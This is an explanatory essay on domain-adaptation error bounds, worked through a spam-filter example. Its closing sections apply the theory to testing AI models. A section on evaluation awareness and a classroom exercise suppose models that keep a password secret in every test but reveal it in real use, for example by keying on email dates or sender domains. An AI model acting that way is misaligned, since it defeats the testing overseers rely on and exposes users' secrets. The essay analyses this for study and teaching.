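One target label was enough to choose between the shifted and mirrored features because they were the only two candidates. A real home mailbox has far more candidates, and the central bound can't narrow them down while λ is unknown. The user's best option is to label some home mail. If she can't, she needs either an assumption about her labels that unlabelled mail can't confirm or a learner that is allowed to refuse to give an answer.

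### How many labels an audit takes

To audit a filter, the user labels a random sample of her home mail and counts the filter's mistakes. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of mistakes among n independent emails is within ε of the true home error with probability at least 1 − δ if n is at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, 738 emails are enough.

| Margin | One filter, chosen beforehand | Best of 20 filters |
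|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,337 |
| 0.02 | 4,612 | 8,356 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 33,424 |

The last column applies if she tests 20 filters on the same sample and keeps the best one, because the union bound must then cover all 20. The formula contains no divergence, VC dimension or λ, so the audit works no matter how much the mail has changed.

Checking a nearly perfect filter takes fewer labels. A filter with a home error of 5% or more has less than a 5% chance of classifying all of 59 random emails correctly. So if the filter gets all 59 right, she can conclude with 95% confidence that its home error is below 5%.

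The sample must represent all the mail the filter will handle. If she samples only her inbox, she leaves out everything the filter has moved to the spam folder, including legitimate mail it moved there by mistake. The overall error rate can also be low even when the filter often misclassifies a rare kind of email. If bank alerts make up 1% of home mail, a sample of 738 contains only about seven of them.

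### Training on both mailboxes

The user can also train on labelled home emails, as long as she keeps them out of the audit. Blitzer and colleagues proved an early bound for training with a weight of α on home mail and 1 − α on work mail, and Ben-David and colleagues worked out which α gives the best guarantee. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the learned filter's home error exceeds the lowest home error in H by at most about twice

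√V × √(α²/n_T + (1 − α)²/n_S) + (1 − α)A,

where n_T and n_S are the numbers of labelled home and work emails. As before, A is half the estimated divergence plus its sampling error plus λ.

We can find when work mail stops helping by starting with home mail alone (α = 1) and shifting a tiny weight η to work mail. This lowers the sampling term by about η√(V/n_T), since work mail's own contribution depends on η² and is negligible, and raises the other term by ηA. The shift therefore helps only if √(V/n_T) > A, or equivalently n_T < V/A², the threshold from the first section. Because the expression is convex in α, a larger shift won't help if a tiny one doesn't.

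With V = 10 and A = 0.5, the threshold is 40 labelled home emails, however much work mail there is. Ben-David and colleagues use V = 1,601 and A = 0.715 for their product reviews, which gives a threshold of about 3,130. They also write that a very small source sample should be ignored even when target labels are scarce, but by their formula the best α is then slightly below 1.

The best α can change abruptly near the threshold. With 10,000 work emails, it is about 0.05 for 20 home labels, 0.37 for 39 and 1 for 40. At 40 labels, however, the expression is between 0.50 and 0.53 for every α, so the choice of α barely affects the guarantee.

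The figure of 40 also omits constants. With the constants in the published theorem and δ = 0.05, the threshold rises to about 3,400, and the guarantee is vacuous even at that threshold. The rule V/A² shows how the threshold depends on V and A, but having 40 labelled home emails is not enough reason for a user to discard her work mail.

Another problem is that A contains λ, so the user needs home labels to find out whether she has enough of them to ignore the work mail.

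Feng and Tian teach a rule that estimates both the divergence and λ from the labelled data. If their sum is at most a constant times √(V/n_T), the learner pools the two mailboxes and counts every email equally. Otherwise, it uses home mail alone. Up to constants, the filter is never worse than one trained on home mail alone, and it is better when the mailboxes are close. With 1,000 home emails, 10,000 work emails and V = 10, the sampling error is on the order of 0.10 for home mail alone and 0.03 for the pooled mail.

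Feng and Tian don't give a value for the constant in the rule. A more practical approach is to train filters with several values of α and compare them on labelled home emails kept out of training. For 20 values and a margin of 0.05, the audit table gives 1,337 emails.

### Negative transfer

Negative transfer occurs when source data make a learner worse on the target. *Overcoming Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) adopts a definition from Wang and colleagues. The negative transfer gap is the target error of a learner that uses source and target data, minus the error of the same learner when it uses only target data. Transfer is negative if the gap is positive.

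Suppose a filter trained on both mailboxes has a home error of 0.16. If training on 200 labelled home emails alone gives an error of 0.10, the gap is 0.06 and the work mail did harm. If the user has only 20 labelled home emails, and training on them alone gives an error of 0.25 while using both mailboxes still gives 0.16, the gap is −0.09 and the same work mail helps. Wang and colleagues accordingly list the algorithm, the number of target labels and the divergence as causes of negative transfer.

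Zhang and colleagues derive a similar list of causes from the central bound. The bound can point to possible causes, but it only limits the target error from above, so a large divergence or λ doesn't show that transfer is negative. They also describe a "transfer signature", the smallest gap that any learning algorithm achieves, and write that negative transfer occurs when this signature is positive. But it can't be positive, because an algorithm that ignores the source data has a gap of zero.

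Many of the nearly 100 methods in the survey use target labels to identify which source examples are reliable. TrAdaBoost, for example, trains a series of classifiers on weighted data from both domains. After each round, it gives more weight to misclassified target examples and less to misclassified source examples. If the user reports the gym's newsletter as spam only at work, those work emails should gradually lose influence.

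Detecting negative transfer can take more labels than training did. Two filters' mistakes on a single email can differ by −1, 0 or 1, so Hoeffding's inequality requires 2,952 labelled emails to measure the difference in their error rates to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. A user with only 200 labels can't reliably detect a difference of 0.06, and a user with 3,000 may have enough to train a good filter without the work mail.

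### How much a source label is worth

The divergence treats the two domains symmetrically, but one mailbox may teach a learner more about the other than the reverse. Hanneke and Kpotufe capture this with the transfer exponent, which they define in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020) by comparing excess errors. A classifier's excess error in a domain is its error there minus that of the classifier in H with the lowest target error. The source has transfer exponent ρ if, for some constant C and every classifier in H,

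excess target error ≤ C × (excess source error)^(1/ρ).

According to *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020), n labelled source examples are then as useful as about n^(1/ρ) labelled target examples. In Feng and Tian's threshold example, the target error was at most twice the source error, so ρ = 1 and a source label is as useful as a target label, up to a constant factor.

For an example with a larger exponent, suppose each email has a score between −1 and 1, and the user regards emails with scores above 0 as spam in both mailboxes. At home, all scores are equally common. At work, scores near 0 are rare, with a density equal to the distance from 0. A filter whose cut-off is a distance r from 0 has a home error of r/2 and a work error of r²/2.

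| Cut-off wrong by | Work error | Home error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

To reduce the home error tenfold, the learner must reduce the work error a hundredfold, so ρ = 2. If we ignore constants, 10,000 labelled work emails help about as much as 100 labelled home emails.

If we swap the source and target mailboxes, ρ = ½ and 100 source labels are as useful as about 10,000 target labels, because the source now has more emails near the cut-off, where labels are most informative. Half the HΔH-divergence is 0.25 in both directions, so the central bound doesn't reflect the difference between them. The bound also never falls below 0.25, although the target error approaches zero as the source error does.

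Hanneke and Kpotufe use such exponents to decide which labels to buy. With ρ = 2, a user who plans to label 10,000 work emails could label 100 home emails instead, which is cheaper unless a home label costs more than 100 times as much as a work label. If the user plans to label only 100 work emails, 10 home emails are enough, and the cost threshold falls to 10 times.

However, ρ depends on the best target classifier, so we can't estimate it from unlabelled data alone. Hanneke and Kpotufe therefore define a second exponent, γ, which depends on the input distributions and not on the label probabilities. Their results still need assumptions about the labels, which Redko and colleagues list as a relaxed form of covariate shift and a condition on label noise.

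The exponent describes what the source data contribute on their own. *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024) distinguishes two regimes for learners with labels from both domains. In the weak regime, the best achievable rate depends on the source data or the target data, but not both. In the strong regime, the two datasets complement each other and the learner can do much better.

Work and home data are complementary if, for example, a user's home labels are either the same as her work labels or exactly reversed. Work mail can show where the boundary between the two labels lies, but not which side is spam at home. A few home labels can determine that, though they would be far too few to find the boundary.

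### Estimating accuracy without target labels

If the user can't label any home mail, she might still hope to estimate how accurate her existing filter is on it. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that this is in general just as hard as finding a good filter.

Even if a user knows the labeled source distribution and the distribution of target inputs exactly, she can determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if this knowledge and her assumptions leave one possible set of target label probabilities. If two sets remain possible, some classifier's accuracy differs between them. Narrowing the possibilities to one set would also tell her which classifier is best.

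The choice between two common assumptions, covariate shift and label shift, matters a lot. Under label shift, the proportion of spam differs between the two mailboxes, but spam looks the same in both, and so does legitimate mail.

Suppose half of work mail is spam, and links appear in 90% of spam and 30% of legitimate mail. A filter that flags every email with a link has an error of 0.20 on work mail. In the home mailbox, 78% of emails contain links.

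- **Covariate shift.** A quarter of emails with links are legitimate, and an eighth of those without links are spam. The home error is 0.78 × 0.25 + 0.22 × 0.125 = 0.2225.
- **Label shift.** The share of links implies that 80% of home mail is spam. The home error is 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.14.

The filter gets worse under one assumption and better under the other, although the unlabelled home mail is the same in both cases. Any method that gives the right answer under covariate shift is therefore wrong under label shift. Garg and colleagues use a similar example with normal distributions and claim that the two errors differ for every classifier. This claim is too strong, since the errors are equal for some cut-off, but one classifier for which they differ is enough for the argument.

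Their own estimation method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), relies on the confidence that a model attaches to each prediction:

1. Measure the model's error on labelled source examples kept out of training.
2. Find the confidence threshold for which the share of source examples below it equals that error.
3. Report the share of target examples below the same threshold as the estimated target error.

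If a filter misclassifies 5% of work emails, the threshold is set so that 5% of work emails have confidence scores below it. If 18% of home emails score below that threshold, the estimated error rate on home emails is 18%. The method is correct only if the threshold that matches the error rate on work emails also matches it on home emails.

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text benchmarks, using target labels only to compute the true accuracies. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for some of their results. "Average confidence" uses the model's mean confidence as the estimate of its accuracy. "Disagreement" trains two networks on the same data with different random choices and uses how often they disagree as the estimate of the error.

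| Target | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 6.23 | 0.80 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.38 | 17.87 | 1.59 |
| Living-17, same subpopulations | 10.46 | 9.87 | 4.21 |
| Living-17, new subpopulations | 26.11 | 23.53 | 11.39 |
| Nonliving-26, new subpopulations | 29.87 | 29.56 | 18.26 |

ATC is better than the two alternatives in every row, but its estimates are off by 11 to 18 points when the target contains new subpopulations of the same classes. A user could not tell from the estimate alone that it had become unreliable.

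Garg and colleagues also analyse a simple model with one feature that determines the label and another that is only associated with it. ATC estimates accuracy correctly when that association changes. But if the target lacks the inputs for which the reliable feature is strongest, ATC can overestimate accuracy. ATC also fails when two users receive the same emails and label them in opposite ways, because the model's confidence is the same for both. A filter with a work error of 5% gets an estimated home error of 5%, but its actual home error is 95%.

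### Limiting the error through disagreement

An estimate that is accurate on average can still be too optimistic about the one mailbox a user cares about. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, aim for an upper limit instead. Their disagreement discrepancy is how much more often two classifiers disagree in the target than in the source:

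Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′).

If the true labels took the place of h′, Δ would be exactly the difference between h's target error and source error. The true target labels are unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with h on the source and disagree with it on the target. They assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

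target error ≤ source error on the sample + critic's discrepancy on the sample + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ)/(2n_S n_T)),

where n_S and n_T are the sizes of the source and target samples. With 10,000 emails from each mailbox and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.03.

We can compare this with the central bound when H contains only filters A and B. If we use exact probabilities instead of samples, each filter's critic is the other filter, and their discrepancy is 0.292 − 0.0745 = 0.2175.

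| Filter | Central bound | Disagreement bound | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.340 | 0.2515 | 0.244 |
| B | 0.3465 | 0.258 | 0.048 |

The disagreement bound is lower by λ, which is 0.0885. Its search also covers one classifier instead of a pair, as with the disparity discrepancy. However, the bound relies on the assumption about the critic. That assumption holds here because the errors of A and B rise by 0.21 and 0.0075 from work to home, both less than 0.2175.

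The assumption fails in the example with alternating email lengths if all the home mail is spam. The filter that flags nothing makes no errors on the work mail, and no critic with a length cut-off has a discrepancy above 1/6. The bound is therefore 1/6, although the filter gets every home email wrong.

Rosenfeld and Garg argue that such cases are implausible because nobody chooses the true labels to make a particular classifier fail. If the classifier would have a low target error under every reasonably simple rule that fits the source labels, they think it more likely that the error is low than that the true rule is very complicated. But they point out that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound. The case for it therefore rests mainly on experiments.

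They tested the bound on 11 image datasets with δ = 0.01. The critics were linear classifiers that used either a network's internal features or its logits, the scores it gives each class. In the table, the gap is the average difference between the predicted and true error. Coverage is the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than predicted. The last two columns are for networks trained with DANN or CDAN, a related domain-adversarial method.

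| Method | Gap | Coverage | Gap, adversarial training | Coverage, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.067 | 30.0% | 0.084 | 18.3% |
| Disagreement, features | 0.281 | 100% | 0.192 | 100% |
| Disagreement, logits | 0.150 | 98.9% | 0.094 | 75.0% |
| Disagreement, logits, no sampling term | 0.083 | 75.6% | 0.064 | 41.7% |

ATC had the smallest gap for ordinary networks, but it was too optimistic in 70% of cases. The limits from critics that used the features were never too low, but they were on average 28 percentage points too high. The limits from logits were tighter and almost always valid.

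The sampling term can dominate when there is little target data. Some targets had as few as 68 images, which makes the term at least 0.18.

The failures after adversarial training occur because DANN and CDAN learn features that make the domains hard to tell apart. A critic with a large discrepancy would tell them apart, so training removes the disagreement that the bound is meant to measure. With the shifted features in the example from Zhao and colleagues, every critic has a discrepancy of zero. The disagreement bound is then zero for a classifier that makes no mistakes on the source but gets every target input wrong.

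Even when a suitable critic exists, training may not find it. A critic should disagree with the classifier on inputs that are more common in the target than in the source, and agree on the rest. Gradient methods can't directly optimise the count of these agreements and disagreements, so Rosenfeld and Garg use a smooth substitute.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that with more than two classes, the critic that minimises this substitute may not have the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic. With ten classes, for instance, the critic should disagree on an input that is 0.8 times as common in the source as in the target, but the substitute makes it agree whenever this ratio is between about 0.56 and 1. The measured discrepancy and the limit on the error can then both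 be too small. The problem doesn't arise for a spam filter with two labels.

Marchant and colleagues changed the part of the loss that rewards disagreement to −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability the critic gives to the classifier's predicted class. They repeated the 2023 experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model, and their loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them.

With either loss, however, the limits failed at a rate above the stated δ when δ was small. Rosenfeld and Garg found no such excess, but they left domain-adversarial networks out of their check. Marchant and colleagues trained some of their models with two such methods, DANN and CDAN, which may explain part of the difference.

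A critic can also serve as an alarm. Ginsberg and colleagues train one to disagree with a model on target data and raise an alarm if it disagrees more often than expected from source data. Marchant and colleagues tested their own loss in this method on a five-class heart-disease dataset, measuring performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The area rose from 0.821 to 0.908 with ten target patients and from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20. If no alarm sounds, the user still has no upper limit on the model's error.

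### Learners that may refuse

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, combine a test with a guarantee. Their learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, and either returns a classifier or refuses. In the simplest setting, some classifier in H is perfect in both domains, so λ = 0. The learner must meet two conditions:

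- **Soundness.** With probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, its classifier has a target error of at most ε.
- **Completeness.** If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Without completeness, a learner could satisfy soundness by always refusing. Soundness has to hold for every possible target distribution, so the user doesn't need to know how her mail has changed.

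Such a test can check for target inputs on which classifiers that fit the source labels disagree. Suppose a filter flags every spam score above some cut-off, and labelled work mail shows that the correct cut-off is between 58 and 62. All cut-offs in this range give the same results for scores outside it. If only 1% of home mail scores fall inside the range, each of these cut-offs has an error of at most 1% on home mail, apart from sampling error. The learner should refuse if half of the scores fall inside it.

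Such a test can accept even when the two mailboxes have nothing in common. In the earlier example with 300-word work emails, the learner can accept if the home emails have 100 words, because the remaining candidates all flag them. If the home emails have 700 words, the candidates disagree, so the learner refuses.

Klivans and colleagues use this idea for half-spaces, which compare a weighted sum of features with a cut-off. It works efficiently if the boundary passes through the origin. For other half-spaces, the number of samples can grow exponentially with the number of features, so they combine it with a method based on moments, which are averages of products of features. The moment method has three steps:

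1. Estimate the target's moments up to degree k, meaning the averages of products of at most k features.
2. Refuse if any of them differs too much from the corresponding source moment.
3. Otherwise, fit a polynomial of degree k to the labelled source data and classify each input by the polynomial's sign.

This works for classes in which every classifier lies between two polynomials whose average squared difference is small in the source. That average depends only on moments, so if the source and target moments match, it is also small in the target, and the true classifier still lies between the two polynomials there. The fitted polynomial's average squared difference from them carries over to the target for the same reason.

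The table gives the running times that Klivans and colleagues prove for d features. O omits constant factors, and Õ also omits logarithmic ones. "Random bits" means that each feature independently takes one of two values with equal probability.

| Classifiers | Distribution of source inputs | Is λ = 0 required? | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces through the origin | Isotropic log-concave, such as the standard normal | No | Polynomial in d/ε |
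| All half-spaces | Standard normal | Yes | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| All half-spaces | Standard normal or random bits | No | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of ℓ half-spaces | Standard normal or random bits | No | d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Random bits | No | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

If we ignore the hidden factors, then with 40 features and ε = 0.1 the time in the second row is about 40^2.3, or 5,000 steps, while the time in the third is 40^100 steps.

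For some classes, the ability to test greatly increases the running time. When there is no shift, known algorithms learn convex sets in time that grows roughly like 2^√d for fixed accuracy. Klivans and colleagues prove that any learner with their guarantee needs time that grows exponentially in d.

If λ isn't zero, the guarantee is only that the target error is at most a constant times λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner of this kind can avoid a term proportional to λ. A user without target labels therefore still has to assume that λ is small.

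The guarantee doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because they concern learners that must always return a classifier, and this learner can refuse. It can refuse when the home emails have 700 words. When the lengths alternate, it may accept because the two mailboxes look similar. If all the home mail is spam, λ is close to 1, and the guarantee holds even if the classifier is wrong about everything.

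The central bound already gives a learner of this kind if computing time is unlimited. The learner computes the divergence and returns no classifier if it is too large. Otherwise, it returns the classifier with the lowest source error, whose target error is at most 2λ + ε. Klivans and colleagues improve on this with tests that are efficient for some classes because they never compute the divergence.

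Real mail is unlikely to meet the conditions in the table, since word counts don't follow a normal distribution and words don't occur independently. Klivans and colleagues explain that a further test can replace the assumption about the source distribution, but the learner could then refuse to train on almost any real mailbox. Completeness also allows the learner to refuse whenever the source and target distributions differ at all, even if the filter would have worked well.

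In a related approach, PQ learning, the learner refuses individual inputs instead of the whole target. It returns a classifier and a region in which to trust it, which would suit a user willing to sort a few doubtful emails herself. A PQ learner can be turned into one that accepts or refuses the whole target. However, PQ learning is equivalent to another learning problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient algorithm even for simple classes.

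### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence from the target | What the user must assume | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| 738 random labelled emails | The sample represents the mail the filter will handle, and she chose the filter beforehand | Home error to within 0.05, with 95% confidence |
| Labelled emails for training, with work mail added by Feng and Tian's rule | Random samples and a class of finite VC dimension | A filter about as good as one trained on home mail alone, or better, up to constants |
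| Few or no labels, with a known transfer exponent | The exponent is correct | n work labels worth about n^(1/ρ) home labels, up to constants |
| Unlabelled emails and ATC | The confidence threshold that matches the error at work also matches it at home | An estimate of home error, with no upper limit |
| Unlabelled emails and a critic | The critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels | An upper limit on home error, with probability 1 − δ |
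| Unlabelled emails and a learner that may refuse | λ is small, and the class and source distribution are among those covered | If the learner accepts, a home error of at most ε when λ = 0, or a constant times λ plus ε otherwise |

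## Whether teachers connect the bounds to untested inputs

A developer who releases an AI model knows how it behaved in tests, but nearly every input it receives afterwards is untested, meaning that nobody has checked the model's output on it. The teaching texts all warn, more or less directly, that a low source error does not guarantee a low target error. None of them applies this warning to AI safety in the parts listed below.

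| Text | Part | Closest statement about source performance | Safety, high-stakes use or unchecked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Yang | Main text of the survey | A model trained in one period or on one device may do worse in another | No mention |
| Redko and colleagues, survey | Introduction, divergence bounds, impossibility theorems, conclusion | Adaptation can fail even when the divergence is zero | No mention |
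| Ben-David, 2012 slides | All | Guarantees depend on assumptions about how the domains are related | No mention |
| Feng and Tian, second lecture | All | Without target labels, a small divergence and a good joint classifier are both necessary | Self-driving and rare diseases as examples, with no discussion of harm |

The table covers the survey by Redko and colleagues, not the longer book.

### What the texts tell students

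Most of the examples have low stakes. Besides the spam filter, Redko and colleagues describe a program that identifies fish in underwater video. Unless an expert adapts it, they expect a program trained on video from the Mediterranean to fail in the Indian Ocean, where fish of the same family can look quite different.

Pan and Yang use the example of locating a person inside a building from the strength of WiFi signals, which change over time and between devices. In the results they collect, an ordinary regression model trained in one period was off by 6.52 metres on average in another, and a transfer method reduced the average error to 2.37 metres. The researchers could calculate both figures only because they knew the true locations in the second period.

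Feng and Tian come closest to discussing a safety problem. They open their second lecture with self-driving cars and write that "we can only rely on the source data to build the model". They then derive bounds on the target error, but they don't return to the car to ask what its makers should do if they can't show that the unknown terms in the bounds are small.

In his slides, Ben-David says one reason to study the theory is to know when not to use a method. The abstract of an earlier talk, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Transfer Learning* (2010), raises the question of which kinds of similarity between tasks are enough for a meaningful error bound. Either would be a natural place to discuss a model that has passed its tests, but the examples in the slides are spam filters and language processing, and the abstract names no application.

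The strongest warning is a remark by Ben-David and co-authors that Redko and colleagues quote in their survey. If the joint error λ is large, "we cannot hope to find a good target hypothesis" by training only on the source. For classifiers in H, this follows from the definition of λ as the smallest sum of source and target errors that any of them can achieve. If λ is 0.60 and a classifier's source error is 0.05, its target error is at least 0.55. When λ is large, a low source error therefore implies a high target error, but nobody can detect this without target labels.

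### What carries over to AI models

We can treat a model's test inputs as the source and the inputs it receives in use as the target. One difference is that a user can run a spam filter on any email she has, but she doesn't have the correct label. With an AI model, the correct behaviour may be obvious, such as never revealing a password, but nobody knows what the model will do with an input it hasn't received yet.

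The core of the impossibility argument still holds after this change. It needs two possibilities that fit everything observed so far but give opposite results elsewhere. When home and work emails alternated in length, the home mail could be all spam or all legitimate. Similarly, one model may keep a password secret in every situation, while another keeps it secret in every test but reveals it in an untested situation. Both models produce the same test results, so repeating the tests can't distinguish them.

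Feng and Tian express the idea in one line, "No algorithm can distinguish f1, f2!" However, their first example of why a good joint classifier is necessary doesn't illustrate it. In that example, the source and target are identical, with label 0 for inputs up to ½ and label 1 for larger inputs. H contains only the classifier that always outputs 1, which has error ½. But the labelled source examples reveal the correct labels, and the theorem on the same slide allows the learner to return classifiers outside H, so it would solve the problem easily.

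The example therefore shows only that H can be too small. Feng and Tian acknowledge on the slide that the labelling can't be learned within H, then move on to the alternating points. A teacher who wants to discuss untested inputs should start with the alternating points.

The argument doesn't show that the two possibilities are equally likely. A developer who understands how a model works may have good reason to rule one out. That reason, like the smoothness assumptions in domain adaptation, has to come from something other than the test results.

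### What does not carry over

The central bound compares two fixed distributions. After a model's release, people find new uses for it, and some of them search for inputs that make it fail. The distribution of inputs then depends on the model, and a sample from the first month may poorly represent the inputs in the second.

The theory does cover posterior drift, one limited kind of change in which the inputs keep the same distribution but the correct labels change. Crammer and colleagues proved a bound for this case, and Feng and Tian present a more general version. For classification error, the learned classifier's target error exceeds the lowest target error of any classifier in H by at most twice the sampling error plus twice the average share of inputs whose labels differ between the training data and the target.

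Suppose the correct labels change for another 1% of inputs each month, and a developer has 1,000 labelled examples from each past month. If the VC dimension is 10 and we ignore constants, training on the last k months adds about 0.2/√k + 0.01(k + 1) to the lowest target error.

| Months of data | Sampling error, doubled | Label changes, doubled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
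| 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Five months of data gives the best guarantee. To calculate it, the developer must know how fast the correct labels change and assume that the inputs don't change. Entirely new kinds of input are even harder to handle. Redko and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no theoretical results for domains whose classes only partly overlap.

Most of the theory assumes that the learner has an unlabelled sample from the target. Before release, a developer may only be able to guess what people will ask. Once the model is in use, the developer can get real inputs from its logs, if allowed to read them, and is then closer to the position of the user with unsorted home mail.

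For learners that must return a half-space, Redko and colleagues conclude that "no amount of labeled source data can compensate" for having no target sample. This was the case in which the user needed to know which lengths of email she would receive at home. The conclusion applies to a specific class of problems, so it doesn't prove that testing before release is pointless.

An error rate of 0.001 would be excellent by the standards of the bounds discussed so far, but over ten million uses it still means 10,000 errors on average. That may be acceptable if the errors are misfiled newsletters but not if they are leaked passwords, and the error rate doesn't reflect this difference.

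Bounds for other losses can account for the severity of mistakes. Redko and colleagues include results for any loss with a maximum value M, but the possible effect of a shift grows with M. If an ordinary mistake has a loss of 1 and a leaked password has a loss of 1,000, a leak that is one percentage point more common in use than in testing raises the average loss by 10, which is more than the loss from making an ordinary mistake on every input.

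Rare failures are also hard to find by sampling. If a model fails on one input in a million, we should expect about ten failures in ten million uses. A tester would need about three million random inputs from real use to have a 95% chance of seeing even one.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

Some models may be able to recognise when someone is testing them, an ability known as evaluation awareness. None of the texts in the table discusses it, but we can deduce its effect on the central bound from the definition of the HΔH-divergence.

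Let a classifier's output be 1 if a model breaks a rule on an input and 0 if it keeps the rule. Suppose H contains one model that always keeps the rule and another that keeps it on every test input but breaks it on every input from real use. The two models never disagree in tests and always disagree in real use, so half the divergence is 1. The bound is then vacuous for every model in H, including the one that always keeps the rule.

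A model can cause problems even if it can't tell most real inputs from test inputs. Suppose it gives each input a score for how much it looks like real use, and 20% of real inputs score above 0.9 but no test inputs do. If the model breaks the rule only when the score is above 0.9, it passes every test and fails on 20% of real inputs.

Researchers often summarise how well a detector works by the area under the ROC curve. Here that is the probability that a random real input scores higher than a random test input, counting ties as one half. We can convert this area into a lower limit on the divergence. Let J be the largest gap, over all cut-offs, between the share of real inputs and the share of test inputs that score above the cut-off. The ROC curve never rises more than J above the diagonal, so the area A is at most 1 − (1 − J)²/2. Rearranging gives

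J ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − A)).

| Area under the ROC curve | J is at least |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 |

If H contains two models that disagree exactly on inputs above the best cut-off, half the divergence is at least J. With an area of 0.90, the upper limit on the error in use is then at least 0.55, even if the model made no mistakes in testing and λ is zero.

As with the domain classifiers discussed earlier, a detector that does badly doesn't show that the tests resemble real use, because the model under test might pick up a clue that the detector missed.

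A vacuous bound also isn't evidence that a model misbehaves, because a model may recognise tests and still behave the same way in them. An experimenter has to measure both how often the model recognises tests and whether this changes its behaviour. For example, the experimenter can give the model the same requests with and without a clue, such as an obviously invented company name, and compare how often it breaks the rule. If the rates are the same, the experimenter has some evidence that this clue doesn't matter, but has learned nothing about other clues.

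More realistic tests can help. If the test inputs are a random sample of real inputs, with all the surrounding information the model would receive, there is no detectable difference between the test and real use. Checking the model's outputs on them is then an ordinary audit of target performance. Matching the inputs themselves is safer than aligning learned features, which may have lost important information, but it is harder to arrange before release.

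### The case against worst-case reasoning

A critic could accept these results and still doubt that they matter for large pretrained models. The training data are so varied that most requests resemble something in them, and people don't choose the correct answers to make a particular model fail. The impossibility theorems rely on labellings that few people would expect in practice. Divergences over every classifier a huge network could represent may also be near their maximum whether or not the network works well.

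Feng and Tian provide some support for this view. They tell students that "All theories are imperfect, but some are useful!" They also warn that divergences can be "over-pessimistic" and call the worst-case standard behind them "quite conservative". In their threshold example, enough source data can make the target error as small as desired, but the divergence term stays at ½.

Experiments on image classifiers partly support the critic. The accuracy estimates of Garg and colleagues were close for natural shifts in ImageNet and much worse for new subpopulations. These results suggest that ordinary shifts are much easier than the worst case. But the accuracy of image classifiers provides little evidence about how often a language model breaks a rule on rare requests.

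Hypothesis transfer learning, another branch of the theory, suits pretrained models better. In this setting, the learner has a source model and a small labelled target sample, but no source data. A company that adapts a model somebody else trained is usually in this position. It can't compute the divergence because it has no source data to compare with its target data.

Redko and colleagues describe a simple version for linear models. The learner fits a new model to the target labels, with a penalty for moving the weights away from those of the source model. To measure the new model's error, the learner retrains it with each target example left out in turn and averages the squared errors on the omitted examples.

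Kuzborskij and Orabona bounded the gap between this average and the true target error. With everything else fixed, their bound is proportional to √(R/m), where R is the source model's own squared error on the target and m is the number of target labels. Reducing R from 0.16 to 0.01 divides the bound by four, as would 16 times as many labels. The bound contains neither a divergence nor λ, and transfer can help even when λ is large.

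There is a theoretical reason to expect a good pretrained model to need few target labels. However, the company has to use some of those labels to find out whether R is small, and because R is an average, a small value doesn't rule out rare and serious failures. The critic is right that a vacuous bound is a poor reason to reject a model, but a developer still needs other evidence to support a claim about rare behaviour.

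### A classroom exercise

The following exercise takes about half an hour and requires only the central bound. Every email asks an assistant to reveal a password, and the assistant should always refuse. H contains three models:

- P always refuses.
- Q refuses if the email has a date before 1 January, and otherwise reveals the password.
- R reveals the password only to senders from one particular domain name.

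All 10,000 test emails are dated before 1 January, and none comes from that domain name. The emails in real use are all dated later, and a tenth of them come from that domain name.

1. **Predict the test results.** All three models pass every test. P and Q never disagree in the tests and always disagree in use, so half the divergence is 1. P is perfect in both domains, so λ = 0. The upper limit on the error in use is 1 for each model.

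2. **Change the dates.** The teacher gives a random half of the test emails dates after 1 January. P and Q now disagree on half of the test emails, so half the divergence falls to ½. Students fill in the table.

| Model | Error in the new tests | Upper limit on error in use | Actual error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Q | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

3. **Decide what follows.** Students receive a model that has passed the new tests and judge three statements about it. "It is not Q" is correct. "It is P" doesn't follow, because R would have passed too. "It is probably R" doesn't follow either, since nothing in the exercise says how likely each model was at the start.

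4. **Collect evidence from real use.** Students calculate how many random real emails they would have to check for a 95% chance of catching R. The answer is 29, because 0.9²⁹ is just below 0.05. They then repeat the calculation for an unknown model with an error rate of 0.001, and find that they need 2,995 emails.

5. **Return to the average.** The teacher asks how many passwords a model with an error rate just under 0.001 could reveal in ten million emails. Students should answer almost 10,000 on average, and then discuss whether they would release a model on the strength of 2,995 emails without a failure.

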